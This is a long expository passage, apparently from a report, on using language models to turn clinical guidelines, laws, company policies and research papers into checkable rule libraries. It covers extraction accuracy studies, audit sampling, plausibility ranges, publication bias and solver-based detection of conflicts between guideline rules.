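Models do better at copying out recommendations that a document states plainly. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark*, clinicians gave at least partial credit to 97% of the extracted recommendations they checked. Recommendation strength was the least accurate field, fully correct in 94.5% of cases. In one of the errors, the model extracted a sentence about patients needing long rehabilitation from a NICE document on nerve transfer surgery. The sentence is sensible advice and reads like a recommendation, but it came from the committee's comments. Storing the section heading with each passage would make such errors easy to spot. The clinicians checked only what the model had extracted, so their figures also don't account for recommendations it missed.

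### The NICE conversion study

In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, researchers followed the process from the guideline text to advice for individual patients. They had Claude Opus 4.5 translate NICE's guidance on diagnosing and staging pancreatic and lung cancer into answer set programming. This is a kind of logic programming in which a solver works out which sets of conclusions are consistent with the rules and facts. The translation has three steps:

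1. Constants. The model lists the medical items in the text under headings such as symptoms, imaging and treatments. For the pancreatic scan rule, these include "CT", "weight loss", "back pain", "urgent" and the age of 60.
2. Predicates. The model defines relations between the constants, such as `have(symptom)` for what the patient has and `consider(imaging, finding)` for what the doctor should consider.
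3. Rules. The model writes the recommendation using those constants and predicates.

The finished pancreatic rule resembles the logic program shown earlier, except that it counts the listed signs and requires at least one of the seven. Experts can correct the constants and predicates before the model writes any rules, so that mistakes in them don't carry over into the rules.

Each prompt contained six worked examples, all from the pancreatic guidance. One of them was the scan rule, so the prompt already included a translation of that rule. The lung guideline is therefore the fairer test.

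The model wrote 40 pancreatic and 56 lung rules. Three clinicians independently compared each rule with the original recommendation, with the help of a version in controlled English. They classified each result as correct, incorrect, missing key information, containing invented content, or not translated. Their agreement was good, with a kappa of about 0.72 for each guideline.

They judged most of the pancreatic translations correct. The most common error was an omission from an otherwise plausible rule. For example, the model dropped the word "urgent", or wrote that a patient needed surveillance without specifying the disease. It also made errors with the order of procedures. When the guideline recommended offering a CT scan before draining the bile duct, the model failed to represent the drainage as a separate procedure. The model rarely invented details, and did so only once in the pancreatic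 rules, where it specified a "pancreatic protocol CT" and the guideline only said CT. Some statements produced no rule because they don't concern individual patients, such as the statement that every cancer alliance should have rapid access to PET-CT scans.

The researchers also gave the model the same examples but asked it to write the rules in one step. On the lung guideline, this worked about as well as the three-step method, with 58.2% of translations correct against 54.8% (p ≈ 0.25). The test used only three scores per method, so it was unlikely to detect a small difference. Without examples, the model wrote no valid programs. Good examples seem to matter more than separate steps, and the main reason to keep the steps is that people can inspect them.

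The three-step method left fewer lung recommendations untranslated. The researchers count this as an advantage, since a partly wrong rule is easier to fix than a missing one. That is true if someone reads every rule, but if experts only check a sample, a plausible rule without the word "urgent" could do more damage than a missing rule, because training would reward answers that omit the urgency.

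The researchers also ran the pancreatic rules on 20 patient descriptions written by oncologists. The model turned each description into facts, and the solver worked out which recommendations applied. On average, 89.4% of the recommendations the system produced were correct (precision), and it produced 76.6% of those it should have (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 82.5%. Together the patients triggered only about 64% of the rules, so the rest went untested.

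The results for individual patients are more worrying than the average. Recommendation 1.1.5 should have applied to seven patients but applied to none of them, accounting for 7 of the 18 misses. The researchers attribute most errors to missing or extra patient facts, which may be the cause here too. The F1 score alone does not show that this rule failed for all seven patients.

### Planning law and company policy

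The Dutch government runs a website where people can check whether they need a permit for something like an alarm system or a wind turbine. Experts have turned the Environment and Planning Act into decision models that produce the answers, and researchers can use these models as a reliable reference for judging machine-generated ones. In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) had GPT-5.1 try to recreate 95 of them from the legal text.

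A list of the questions each model had to include, with their possible answers, helped most. It made the structure of the results 37% to 54% more similar to the official models, depending on their type. Adding labels for who does what to whom made almost no further difference. But Graus took the list from the finished official model. Without one, a legal expert would have to write the list and so decide which facts matter, which is a large part of turning a law into code.

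Graus could run 58 of the models on every combination of inputs, or 13,080 cases in total. On average, the generated models gave the official answer 51–53% of the time. GPT-5.1 made five attempts at each model, with a different worked example each time. Its best attempt gave the official answer in every case for a third of the models, and in at least 90% of cases for half of them. GPT-5.1 can therefore often do the task, but a developer without the official model can't tell which attempt is best.

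Reviewers can't judge whether a model gives the right answers by how closely it resembles the official version. A model for wind turbine noise closely resembled the official one but gave the same answer in only 30% of cases, while a model for alarm systems was right every time despite using two decision tables where the experts had used nine. An expert should therefore run the rules on cases as well as read them. Long sentences and frequent cross-references in the source text also tended to produce models whose structure was less like the official one, at least among models for deciding whether someone needs a permit, so reviewers could start with those passages.

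Company policies are often vaguer than laws, because they describe preferences and give examples. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) used a company's 95 guidelines for reviewing non-disclosure agreements. One concerns whether the contract requires confidential information shared orally to be confirmed in writing within ten days. A model first rewrites each guideline to capture its effect, so that the rule doesn't depend on the guideline's wording. It then writes the rule in logic, along with true-or-false questions about the contract. At review time, a model answers the questions, and a solver applies the rule.

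The company's legal team had verified the right answers for all 95 guidelines on five contracts, or 475 decisions. PolicyGuard got 93.4% right, but calling every clause compliant would have scored 86.5%. Its F1 score for finding violations, a more informative measure, was 73.7%, against about 43% for the best ordinary prompt. Clear wording helped even without code. Adding the rewritten rule to an ordinary prompt raised accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%, about half of the total improvement.

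Malik and colleagues also test every rule separately. They take a compliant clause, rewrite it so that it breaks the policy, check the result by hand and see whether the system flags it. A test like this could have exposed the problem with recommendation 1.1.5. But it only catches rules that miss violations. Catching rules that flag compliant clauses requires also testing each rule on a compliant example.

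### Auditing the finished rules

Programs and models can find many errors before an expert sees the rules. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) extracted decision trees and other records from 436 topic summaries in BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. A program checks for loops in the trees, empty required fields, branches that don't end in a treatment, and duplicates. Models then check the clinical content and compare each record with the source, flagging any logic that the source doesn't contain.

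Another check is to translate each rule back into ordinary language and have a model compare it with the original. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested this on rules about who may use which data, and the check caught 26 of 31 errors. When a model from a different family made the comparison, it caught 24. In 18 of the errors, the rule recorded a permission or duty only as one thing belonging to another. The check caught 17 of these but only 9 of the other 13. The errors it missed dropped a condition or named the wrong object while staying close to the original wording. Omissions were also the most common error in the NICE study, so human auditors should look for them first.

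Checks can also contain the same mistakes they are meant to find. Bergamaschi and colleagues generated patient cases and marking criteria from their extracted records, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96.2% when it could consult the matching record. If an extraction error got past the checks, it would be in the record, the case and the criteria, so the score wouldn't reveal it. Similarly, Bae found that giving models the right legal provisions helped them write better rules, but for three of the four models the advantage was smaller when he compared the rules with company records than with his own reading of the law. He notes that this difference is partly a result of how the comparison works.

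Medicine rarely has such records, because a patient's treatment doesn't show what the guideline recommended, whereas a company's disclosed status is good evidence of how the law applied to it. So expert review remains the main test, and the reviewers should be people who didn't build the rules. Lu and colleagues reviewed their own guideline code and say that this isn't independent clinical validation. The annotation procedure that Datla and colleagues used would also suit an audit. Their raters first practised on 30 items, and 5% of later assignments contained items with known answers, to show whether any rater's standards were drifting.

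Experts can't usually check everything, so they check a random sample. Suppose a library has 5,000 rules, and auditors find that 12 out of 300 are wrong. The error rate in the sample is 4%, which would mean 200 wrong rules in the library, but another sample would give a different figure. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

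Here p is the error rate in the sample, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.04 and n = 300, the interval runs from about 2.3% to 6.9%, or roughly 115 to 343 wrong rules. Narrowing it to about ±1 percentage point would require a sample of nearly 1,500. Even if the auditors found no errors in 300 rules, the upper limit would be 1.3%, or 63 wrong rules.

Datla and colleagues estimate that an experienced annotator needs 5 to 8 minutes to write a rule by hand. If checking a rule takes as long, checking 300 would take 25 to 40 hours and checking all 5,000 would take about 420 to 670. This calculation covers only the rules in the library. To estimate how many rules are missing, auditors need a second sample, of passages from the source documents, and should check whether the library contains each passage's rules.

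Random sampling also counts a wrong dose and a wrong follow-up date equally. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark*, a model classed 6,632 of the 32,155 recommendations, about a fifth, as safety-critical, meaning that a mistake could cause death or severe harm within hours or days. At that rate, a library of 5,000 rules would have about 1,030 safety-critical ones, and a random sample of 300 would include only about 62 of them. Even if all 62 were correct, up to 5.8% of the safety-critical rules, or about 60, could still be wrong. Experts should check every safety-critical rule and sample the rest.

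## Finding valid ranges and failure conditions in papers and databases

Research papers rarely contain direct instructions like those in a medical guideline, which tells doctors who should have a scan. A typical paper on solar cells reports that a team heated a film to 100 °C for ten minutes and made a cell with an efficiency of 21%. It doesn't give the range of temperatures that would have worked, and the team may not know it. To find a valid range, a developer has to collect the same quantity from many papers, keep each value together with its conditions, and decide where the limits lie. Failure conditions are even harder to find, because researchers are less likely to publish failures than successes.

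### Attaching values to the right experiment

*VerifiedLab* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can collect such values for perovskite solar cells, which are named after the crystal structure of their light-absorbing layer. A paper on these cells often describes several devices, and it may give the best efficiency in a table, the recipe in the methods section, and the stability test in a supplementary figure.

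Experimentalists wrote a schema of 97 fields describing a paper's best-performing device. The fields cover reference data, the cell's definition, its layers, synthesis, fabrication, electrical performance and stability. The schema records numbers with their units and lists layers in order, and "Null" means only that the paper doesn't give the value.

The schema comes with two sets of rules. The extraction rules cover how to choose the best device, which evidence to prefer, how to match sample codes between the article and its supplement, and when to write "Null". They forbid filling a field from general knowledge. The checking rules define when two values count as the same. For example, two names for the same chemical count as a match, but a ratio and its reverse don't. Any change to a field, tolerance or rule requires a new version number, so users can tell which rules produced a record.

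Experts prepared reference records containing 13,350 values for 150 papers. Yao and colleagues then ran 18 models as extractors on the 100 papers for which experts had filled in the full schema. The correct entry for many fields is "Null", so a completely empty record would score 36.4%. The two open-weight models scored close to that because they left so many fields blank. The strongest proprietary models recovered most of each record. For most proprietary models, wrong values were the most common error, ahead of missing values.

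The models were best at extracting values that a paper states only once. They did worse on conditions tied to a single processing step or test, and worst on ordered or multi-part entries such as a stack of layers or a list of concentrations. They nearly always got the speed and time of spin-coating right, but in the stability fields they often invented test conditions that the paper didn't report. Strong and weak models failed on mostly the same fields, which suggests that the task itself is difficult. Yao and colleagues conclude that the models have the chemical knowledge but can't reliably link a value to the device, step and condition that produced it.

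Matching a value to the wrong sample can ruin a range, and the error can be hard to notice. Suppose a paper describes one cell heated to 100 °C with an efficiency of 21%, and another heated to 150 °C with an efficiency of 9%. If a model swaps the temperatures, every number in the record is still real and plausible, but the library now contains false evidence that the hotter treatment works better.

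The extraction rules raised every model's overall score. They helped most with fields that follow a convention, such as the flag for whether a layer was deposited in two stages. They sometimes made results worse when the model had to combine evidence from across the paper, for example to list the starting compounds.

### Where written rules helped the judges

Yao and colleagues also tested models as judges. Each judge used the rule for a field to decide whether an extracted value matched the experts' value. Even without the rules, three proprietary models agreed with experts on most decisions. With the rules, they disagreed on only a few per thousand, and the weakest of the three improved the most.

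The researchers then tested ten open-weight judges with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from four model families. Of the 9,700 fields in the test, 4,502 had at least one missing value and could be settled by a program. The judges decided the other 5,198. The rules helped almost every judge. In three of the four families, the smallest model with the rules beat the largest without them, and in the fourth the difference was too small to show which did better. The judges were scored against expert-audited decisions by OpenAI's o3 model, so some of the improvement may come from small models adopting o3's conventions.

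Nearly all the decisions the rules changed went from "no match" to "match". Without rules, judges rejected correct values that were written differently, such as an abbreviated journal name or another term for the same deposition method. Two of the ten judge models already accepted almost every correct value but also accepted wrong ones. The rules didn't help these two, because rules about what counts as equivalent can't make a lenient judge stricter.

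Overall accuracy hides this weakness because about 89% of the pairs that o3 labelled were true matches, so a judge that accepted everything would score about the same. Wrong acceptances are more dangerous to a rule library than wrong rejections, since a wrongly accepted value can move the edge of a range, while a wrong rejection loses only one data point. Developers should therefore test judges on deliberately faulty values, such as reversed ratios and layers from another device, and report those results separately.

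The researchers then processed 10,258 papers published between 2021 and April 2025. They used GPT-5-mini as the extractor because it cost several times less with little loss of accuracy. GPT-5-mini and o3 then judged every field, and their accuracy figures for each category differed by less than one percentage point. This agreement is weak evidence that the extractions were accurate, because GPT-5-mini was judging its own output and the two models could share mistakes. Stability was the least reliable category, and Yao and colleagues excluded it from their analyses. Unfortunately, it contains much of the evidence about when these cells fail.

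### Checking numbers against one another

A program can detect some extraction errors without an expert's answer to compare against. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (Shabih, Näsström et al., 2026) describes PERLA, a database that uses a language model to extract results from new papers. A program then searches the paper for each extracted number in different forms, so an efficiency of 21.3% could match 21.30, 21% or 0.213. If the program finds none of these, it treats the value as invented and removes it.

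A second check uses the definition of efficiency. Under standard illumination,

efficiency (%) = current density (mA/cm²) × voltage (V) × fill factor (%) ÷ 100

The fill factor is the cell's maximum power divided by the product of its highest current and highest voltage. PERLA discards an entry if the calculated and reported efficiencies differ by more than 0.2 percentage points. For example, a cell with a current density of 24.0, a voltage of 1.12 and a fill factor of 79% has an efficiency of 21.2%. If the model instead records a voltage of 1.02 from another cell in the paper, the calculated efficiency is 19.3% and PERLA discards the entry. But no simple formula connects the heating temperature to the efficiency, so the check would miss the swapped temperatures in the earlier example.

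Shabih and colleagues found that 99.6% of PERLA's model-extracted entries pass this check, compared with 82.2% of 40,640 entries in an older, manually filled database. This comparison is weak evidence about whether models or people extract data more accurately, because PERLA had already discarded entries that failed. Some manual entries may also be averages over several cells, which needn't satisfy the formula exactly.

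People find this work difficult too. Thirteen perovskite researchers corrected draft records for a set of papers, and all of them agreed in only 13% of cases. They often disagreed about which performance figures belonged to the same device. Someone therefore needs to resolve disagreements in expert records before using them to score a model.

### Setting the limits

Once the values are reliable, someone has to turn them into a range. There are at least four kinds of limit, and whoever writes the rule record should specify which kind it contains.

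| Kind of limit | What determines it | Example | What to do with a value outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | A law of nature, under stated assumptions | The maximum efficiency of a solar cell with one absorbing layer | Reject it, unless an assumption doesn't hold |
| Instrument limit | What the equipment can measure | A glucose meter that reads from 20 to 600 mg/dL | Use another instrument, or record "above 600" |
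| Observed percentiles | Values in past reports | The middle 98% of published efficiencies | Send it to a person |
| Expert bound | Specialists' judgment | The highest body temperature that doctors consider credible | Check the unit and the circumstances, then ask an expert |

In an invented example, a library holds 5,000 efficiencies of perovskite cells with one absorbing layer. The developer sets the valid range at 5–24.5%, the 1st to 99th percentiles. A new paper then reports a record efficiency of 26.5%, which the range excludes.

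A percentile range of reported solar cell efficiencies can exclude a record result that the physical limit allows. The Shockley–Queisser limit is the highest efficiency that a cell with one absorbing layer can reach, and it depends on the bandgap, the energy needed to free an electron in the material. For a bandgap of 1.5 eV, the limit is roughly 32% under standard sunlight. The record cell has a current density of 26.2 mA/cm², a voltage of 1.19 V and a fill factor of 85%, which give an efficiency of 26.5%, so the result is consistent and physically possible. If a developer used the percentile range as a training reward, a model would lose marks for correctly reporting 26.5% but not for misreporting the efficiency as 24%.

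A range from the 1st to the 99th percentile always excludes about 2% of the data it comes from, whether or not those values are wrong. In the 8,450 records that Yao and colleagues used to predict efficiency, that would be about 169 records. The excluded values at the top are the best results in the field, which people are most likely to ask about. With only 50 reports, the 99th percentile is roughly the highest value published so far.

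Percentiles also change as technology improves. In those records, 43.5% of the cells from papers published up to 2023 had an efficiency above 20%, compared with 65.5% for 2025. A range based on the older papers would make many ordinary new cells look exceptional.

Physical limits have the opposite weakness of letting through many wrong values. If a model misreads 19% as 29%, the result is still below 32%. The limits also depend on assumptions. The 32% figure applies to one absorbing layer in unconcentrated sunlight, so a tandem cell, which stacks two or more absorbers, can correctly exceed it. The rule's scope has to include these conditions.

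A cut-off can also be used to exclude certain types of device. PERLA rejects efficiencies of 27.5% or more and voltages of 1.56 V or more to keep out tandem cells and modules. This works only while cells with one absorbing layer stay below those limits, and they may soon exceed them. *Self-Driving Laboratories Drive Perovskite Solar Cells Toward Reproducible Manufacturing at 28% Efficiency* sets a goal above PERLA's efficiency limit. Yao and colleagues set their filter at 30%, which leaves more room. Recording the type of cell and filtering on that would be safer than using either number.

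For most quantities, it is best to reject values outside the physical limit and to flag values that are physically possible but outside the observed percentiles. A person should review flagged values, which shouldn't automatically lower a model's reward.

### Plausibility limits in health records

Medicine has a large public collection of bounds set by experts. OHDSI, an international network for research on health records, maintains the Data Quality Dashboard, which flags suspicious entries in hospital databases. The dashboard has 20 types of check, which expand to more than 3,300 individual checks (Blacketer, 2026, *Failure Thresholds and How to Change Them*).

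Each plausibility check uses two numbers. One is the limit on the value, such as 365 days for the supply of a drug on one prescription. The other is the share of records that may break the limit before the whole check fails, which is 1% by default for upper limits. This share allows for rare but genuine cases. The same allowance doesn't work directly in a rule library, because a model's answer usually contains only one value, which is too few to calculate a meaningful share. This is another reason to flag values that break the limit for review.

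Three physicians reviewed the limits for laboratory tests, according to a reply quoted in *plausibleLow and plausibleHigh for Concept ID*, a discussion on OHDSI's forum. The limits are supposed to catch biologically implausible values, not results that are merely abnormal. However, the user who started the discussion had found a lower limit of 1 mg/dL for bilirubin, which doctors measure to check the liver. Healthy people often have less than that, and all of the user's data seemed to be failing.

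Tajanen, in *Data Quality Dashboard, Control files and Thresholds*, reported similar problems at a university hospital. The dashboard flagged blood calcium below 7 mmol/L, but the hospital's normal range is 2.15 to 2.7, so every record failed. The limit was probably meant for mg/dL, since 7 mg/dL is about 1.75 mmol/L. The upper limit for albumin, a blood protein, was 18 g/L, below the normal range of 34 to 48. Blacketer replied that the team had found several limits that didn't match their units, and invited corrections.

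A simple check would have caught all three errors. Every plausibility range should contain the whole normal range for the same test and unit, and a program can compare the two before anyone uses the rule. Without this check, training would penalize a model for every correct calcium value.

Tajanen also asked whether the hospital's many seriously ill patients could explain some of the failures. Unit errors probably explain many of them, but the patient population still matters when setting limits from data. Percentiles from a general practice would exclude many real values from intensive care, so the record should include the population the data came from.

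### Where failure conditions are written down

Drug labels are among the best sources of failure conditions because they list contraindications, the situations in which a patient must not take the drug. In *Development and analysis of a SmPC-based machine-readable dataset of contraindications*, Schechner, Andrikyan and colleagues (2026) extracted 4,676 contraindications from the official product information for the 688 most prescribed drugs in Germany. They could express only 2,129 (45.5%) in standard medical codes. The share was highest for conflicts between two named drugs, at 81%, but only 41% for contraindications involving a disease or other clinical condition.

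Many of the rest contained phrases such as "clinically relevant", or applied only to one way of giving the drug or for a limited time. The researchers left these out to avoid false alarms in hospital software. A rule library could keep them as sentences for a judge to apply, but the judge would have to guess what "clinically relevant" means.

Kidney function shows how a vague term can be turned into a number. Some drug labels give a threshold directly, such as metformin's filtration rate below 30 mL/min. Where a label says only "moderate" or "severe" kidney insufficiency, Schechner and colleagues used thresholds of 60 and 30 from an international guideline. This is sensible, but the rule then comes from the label and the number from the guideline, so the record should cite both.

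The omitted conditions can determine whether a drug combination is dangerous. *Contraindicated drug–drug interactions and associated adverse drug reactions*, a study of 4,543 children in hospital, checked flagged combinations against patient records. Erythromycin, an antibiotic, is contraindicated with certain other drugs only when given intravenously. Potassium is contraindicated with spironolactone unless the patient's potassium is low. A machine-readable record that lists only the two drugs would wrongly flag the combination for a patient with low potassium.

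Incident reports show which failures people have noticed. *Estimating risk of reported versus theoretical drug-drug interactions in headaches medicine* compared DrugBank, a drug database, with FAERS, the US regulator's collection of side effect reports. Of 874 possible pairs of a drug that stops headaches and one that prevents them, DrugBank listed interactions for 628 and FAERS had reports of interactions for 151. A pair without a report may still be unsafe, because doctors may rarely prescribe the two drugs together and don't have to report the problems they see. A report also doesn't prove that the drugs caused the problem.

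In engineering and laboratory work, failure-mode records list how each part of a system can fail, with the causes and effects. Troubleshooting sections of manuals start from the symptom. If a manual for copying DNA lists "temperature too high" as a reason for getting no product, a developer can reverse the entry to get a failure condition: if the temperature is too high, the reaction may yield no product. The manual may not include the temperature limit, so the developer may also need a range from papers.

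A published negative result is the most direct evidence of where a method fails, since it gives the conditions in which the failure occurred. A retraction is much less informative because it removes support for a result without showing that the opposite is true. The library loses a data point and doesn't gain a failure condition.

### How little drug-interaction databases overlap

Importing a good database may not spare a developer this work, because professionally compiled databases can differ widely even when they cover the same subject. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) compared the complete lists of drug interactions from a British, a French and an American source. Together the lists contained 121,351 interacting pairs, of which only 5.7% were in all three and 78% were in just one.

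The sources list different interactions partly because they cover different drugs. Micromedex, the American source, has about twice as many ingredients as either of the others. Even when Kontsioti and colleagues counted only the ingredients that all three cover, just 15.6% of the interacting pairs appeared in all three sources, and more than half appeared in only one. Interactions that a source rated as critical were more likely to appear in another source.

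Narrower comparisons give similar results. Coumau, Gaspar and colleagues (2024), in *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants*, looked at six blood-thinning drugs in three databases used in Switzerland. Of the 2,496 interactions, 13.2% appeared in all three databases and 63.8% in only one. For herbal medicines, *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions* found that 2 of 120 herb-drug pairs appeared in all four databases and 104 in only one.

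The databases also rate the same interactions differently. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, Micromedex rated 65 of 107 interactions as major, Lexicomp 17, and Drugs.com 24.

These differences needn't be mistakes. A Danish study, *Drug dosage modifications in 24 million in-patient prescriptions covering eight years*, combined 15 sources and also found little overlap, which it attributes partly to the sources' different purposes. For example, some cover only HIV or cancer drugs. The teams that compile the sources may also require different amounts of evidence before listing an interaction.

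The choice of database therefore decides much of what a library's rules cover. Keeping only the pairs that all three of Kontsioti's sources share would leave 6,970 and discard many real interactions. Keeping every pair would bring in many warnings with little clinical importance. A better default is to import all the pairs but record which sources list each one and how they rate it, and have pharmacists review the severe pairs that only one source lists. The library should treat any pair missing from every source as unknown.

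### What unreported failures do to a library

Publication bias affects ranges and failure conditions differently. Yao and colleagues' database includes only the best cell from each paper, and researchers are more likely to publish good results. A model that learned a "typical" efficiency from this database would overestimate the efficiency someone would get when following the same recipe for the first time.

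The effect on failure conditions can be much larger. Let s be the true success rate of a method in certain conditions, a the chance that a team publishes a success, and b the chance that it publishes a failure. The success rate in the literature is then

apparent success rate = sa ÷ (sa + (1 − s)b)

Suppose 100 teams try heating a film to 150 °C and it works for 20 of them. If 90% of the successes and 2.5% of the failures are published, the literature contains 18 successes and 2 failures. The method appears to work 90% of the time, but it actually works 20% of the time. A developer who sets the valid range from these papers would include 150 °C, and collecting more papers of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

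How a pipeline gathers papers can add to the bias. Over 106 days, PERLA found 311 relevant papers but could extract data from only the 75 that were open access. It also doesn't read figures or supplementary files, which often contain the details of stability tests. If a team mentions a failed variant only in the supplement, PERLA will miss it.

Developers shouldn't treat a lack of reported failures as evidence that a setting is safe. For each range, a record should give the number of reports, the number of separate laboratories they came from, and whether any of those laboratories tested values outside the range. If nobody reported a test above 120 °C, the range should end there and be marked "untested above" rather than "fails above". Laboratory notebooks and interviews with experienced researchers are probably the best sources of unreported failures, since people usually remember which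 settings ruined their samples.

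## Finding and settling conflicts between rules

A rule library that combines several sources will contain conflicting rules, even if every rule matches its source exactly. For example, a woman may have type 2 diabetes, damaged kidneys and blood pressure low enough to make her dizzy. One guideline recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a diabetes drug that also protects the kidneys, while another forbids them for anyone with symptoms of low blood pressure. No answer about her treatment can satisfy both rules, and a judge that grades one criterion at a time won't detect the conflict. Developers therefore need to find conflicts before training begins.

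### Kinds of interaction

*Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* classifies pairs of rules by comparing their conditions and then their actions. The examples and counts below come from its study of 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors. The filtration rate measures kidney function, and lower values mean worse function.

| Kind | Conditions | Actions | Example | Pairs found |
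|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete redundancy | Identical | Same | Two rules to avoid the drug in severe liver impairment | 16 |
| Contained redundancy | One falls inside the other | Same | Prioritise the drug in diabetes with high heart risk; add it in diabetes with treated kidney disease | 57 |
| Intrinsic conflict | Identical | Incompatible | Continue the drug at a filtration rate below 15; stop it below 15 | 37 |
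| Implication conflict | One falls inside the other | Incompatible | Never give metformin below 30; avoid it below 45 | 115 |
| Local conflict | They overlap, but neither contains the other | Incompatible | Recommend the drug in diabetes with a rate of 30–45; forbid it in symptomatic low blood pressure | 2,442 |

Redundant rules, though harmless in a reference book, lead to redundant criteria in a rubric. Some apparent conflicts, as in the metformin example, are only differences in strength. A doctor who withholds metformin from a patient with a rate of 25 follows both rules. A grader still needs to know which wording applies, because an answer that calls metformin "best avoided" for this patient meets the weaker rule but fails the stronger one.

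### Testing two rules with a solver

The SGLT2 study used a solver called Z3, which returns an example whenever the statements it receives can all be true together. For the woman's two rules, a program first confirms that both concern the same drug and that one allows it while the other prohibits it. It then tests three combinations of the conditions:

```
A = diabetes and egfr >= 30 and egfr <= 45     (recommend the drug)
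B = symptomatic_low_blood_pressure             (forbid the drug)

A and B       possible: diabetes, egfr 38, low blood pressure
A and not B   possible: diabetes, egfr 38, normal blood pressure
B and not A   possible: no diabetes, egfr 90, low blood pressure
```

Here "egfr" is the estimated filtration rate. The first result describes a patient to whom both rules apply, so the rules conflict. The other two show that each rule also covers patients the other does not, so the conflict is local. If "A and not B" had been impossible, every patient covered by A would also be covered by B, and the conflict would be an implication conflict. If "B and not A" had been impossible as well, the two rules would cover the same patients and the conflict would be intrinsic. If "A and B" had been impossible, no patient could trigger both rules.

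The method scales well. A library of 5,000 rules has about 12.5 million pairs, but a program can skip every pair that doesn't mention the same drug or test.

The solver's results depend heavily on definitions, though. It may return a pregnant man as its example unless the library rules that out. If one rule uses "low blood pressure" and another uses "systolic pressure below 90", the solver treats these as unrelated facts that can occur in any combination. It could then report an intrinsic conflict as a local one, or find a conflict where there is none. The contained redundancy in the table also depends on definitions, because the second group of patients falls inside the first only if the library defines diabetes with kidney disease as high heart risk.

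The study also classifies rules about different drugs as independent. Suppose one rule recommends drug X for the heart, another recommends drug Y for pain, and a third forbids taking X with Y. Comparing only the first two rules would miss the conflict, which appears only when the solver checks all three together. People with several diseases often take several drugs, so a library should include its drug-interaction rules in these tests.

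### The study of SGLT2 guidelines

The 12 guidelines came from branches of the Chinese Medical Association and related societies, including specialists in diabetes, heart disease, kidney disease and the care of older people. The language model DeepSeek-V3.1 matched the terms in each recommendation to standard medical codes, turned them into conditions and assembled the rules.

An author trained in both medicine and data science then audited 565 rules. A rule passed only if its conditions and action matched the source exactly, and 80.1% did. Lost context caused 63 of the 111 errors. For example, a recommendation from a section headed "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes) could become a rule for all patients. The model also misidentified drugs (23 cases), distorted conditions (14) and misstated the strength or direction of the advice (9). Lost context is especially harmful when looking for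 conflicts, because a rule that is too broad overlaps with rules meant for other patients.

The researchers corrected the errors before running the solver on the whole collection. They report in the abstract that 90.6% of conflicts are local, meaning that they arise only in patients who meet the conditions of two different rules, but this doesn't match their own counts. The table lists 2,442 local conflicts out of 2,594, which is 94.1%, or 91.6% if the redundant pairs are included in the total.

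The researchers conclude that guidelines for single diseases are structurally inadequate for patients with several. The count is weaker support for this than it looks, because it counts pairs of rules, and fifty rules recommending a drug for different groups and fifty forbidding it in different circumstances can produce 2,500 local conflicts. The researchers describe the woman's case as a deadlock between long-term kidney protection and immediate safety. But many doctors would probably read the warning about low blood pressure as an exception to the recommendation, and this reading would settle many of the pairs. The 37 intrinsic conflicts are rarer but harder to settle, because the rules give opposite advice for exactly the same patients.

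The study also compared the pipeline with language models that read the rules directly. The test contained 226 pairs of rules, of which 97 conflicted, 69 were redundant and 60 didn't interact. Without human corrections, the pipeline had an F1 score of 0.861 for finding conflicts. GPT-5 came second with 0.298. When GPT-5 reported a conflict, it was right 75% of the time, but it found only 19% of the conflicts. The gap was much smaller for redundancy, where the pipeline scored 0.729 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.616.

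These scores probably overstate the pipeline's accuracy. The researchers built the test from the pipeline's own output, which clinical experts had corrected. A conflict that both the pipeline and the experts missed would not be in the test, so it couldn't lower the pipeline's score. The test also kept all the rare kinds of pair but only a sample of the common ones, so only 20 of its 97 conflicts are local and the overall score mostly reflects the other kinds. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and newer models may do better. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason to have a solver compare the conditions and use the language model for translation.

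### How often guidelines disagree

In *Recommendations for the primary prevention of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease in primary care*, Bredehorst, González-González and colleagues (2025) compared guidelines by hand. They collected 581 recommendations from 26 guidelines on preventing heart disease and strokes in people who don't yet have narrowed arteries, and grouped them into 124 clusters, each answering one clinical question. Only 44 clusters (35%) were consistent, and only four of those were highly consistent with a large body of good evidence. Consistency was this low even though 21 of the 26 guidelines were rated "very good" for their methods.

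Bredehorst and colleagues rated 57 of the other 80 clusters as only slightly inconsistent and 11 as highly inconsistent. They compared the strength of each recommendation and the grade of its evidence as well as its content, so not every inconsistent cluster contains a contradiction. In one highly inconsistent cluster, one guideline recommended that doctors systematically screen people for heart risk, another favoured assessing people when they came in for something else, and a third advised against systematic screening.

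Guidelines disagree about statins for people aged 75 and over in a way that a solver could easily miss. One guideline suggests considering them for people without diabetes whose ten-year risk is at least 7.5%. Another states that there is too little evidence to judge the benefits and harms. The second position neither allows nor prohibits statins, and the list of actions in the SGLT2 study has no entry for it. A library needs an explicit value for "insufficient evidence". Otherwise the second guideline produces no rule, and the first guideline's recommendation appears undisputed.

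Agreement between guidelines can also be misleading. In 29 of the 44 consistent clusters, the guidelines' advice matched even though the evidence conflicted. Another 136 topics appeared in only one guideline, so there was nothing to compare them with.

### Ways to settle a conflict

Developers should first check that a conflict is real, because many apparent conflicts will come from lost context or unlinked definitions. If the conflict is real, they can choose from several methods, none of which works for every conflict.

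A principle familiar from law is to apply the more specific rule. This works well for implication conflicts, since the people who wrote a separate rule for patients with a filtration rate below 30 presumably had a reason. It can't settle the woman's case, because neither low blood pressure nor kidney disease is a special case of the other. It also fails when the narrower rule is an old exclusion that later trials have shown to be unnecessary.

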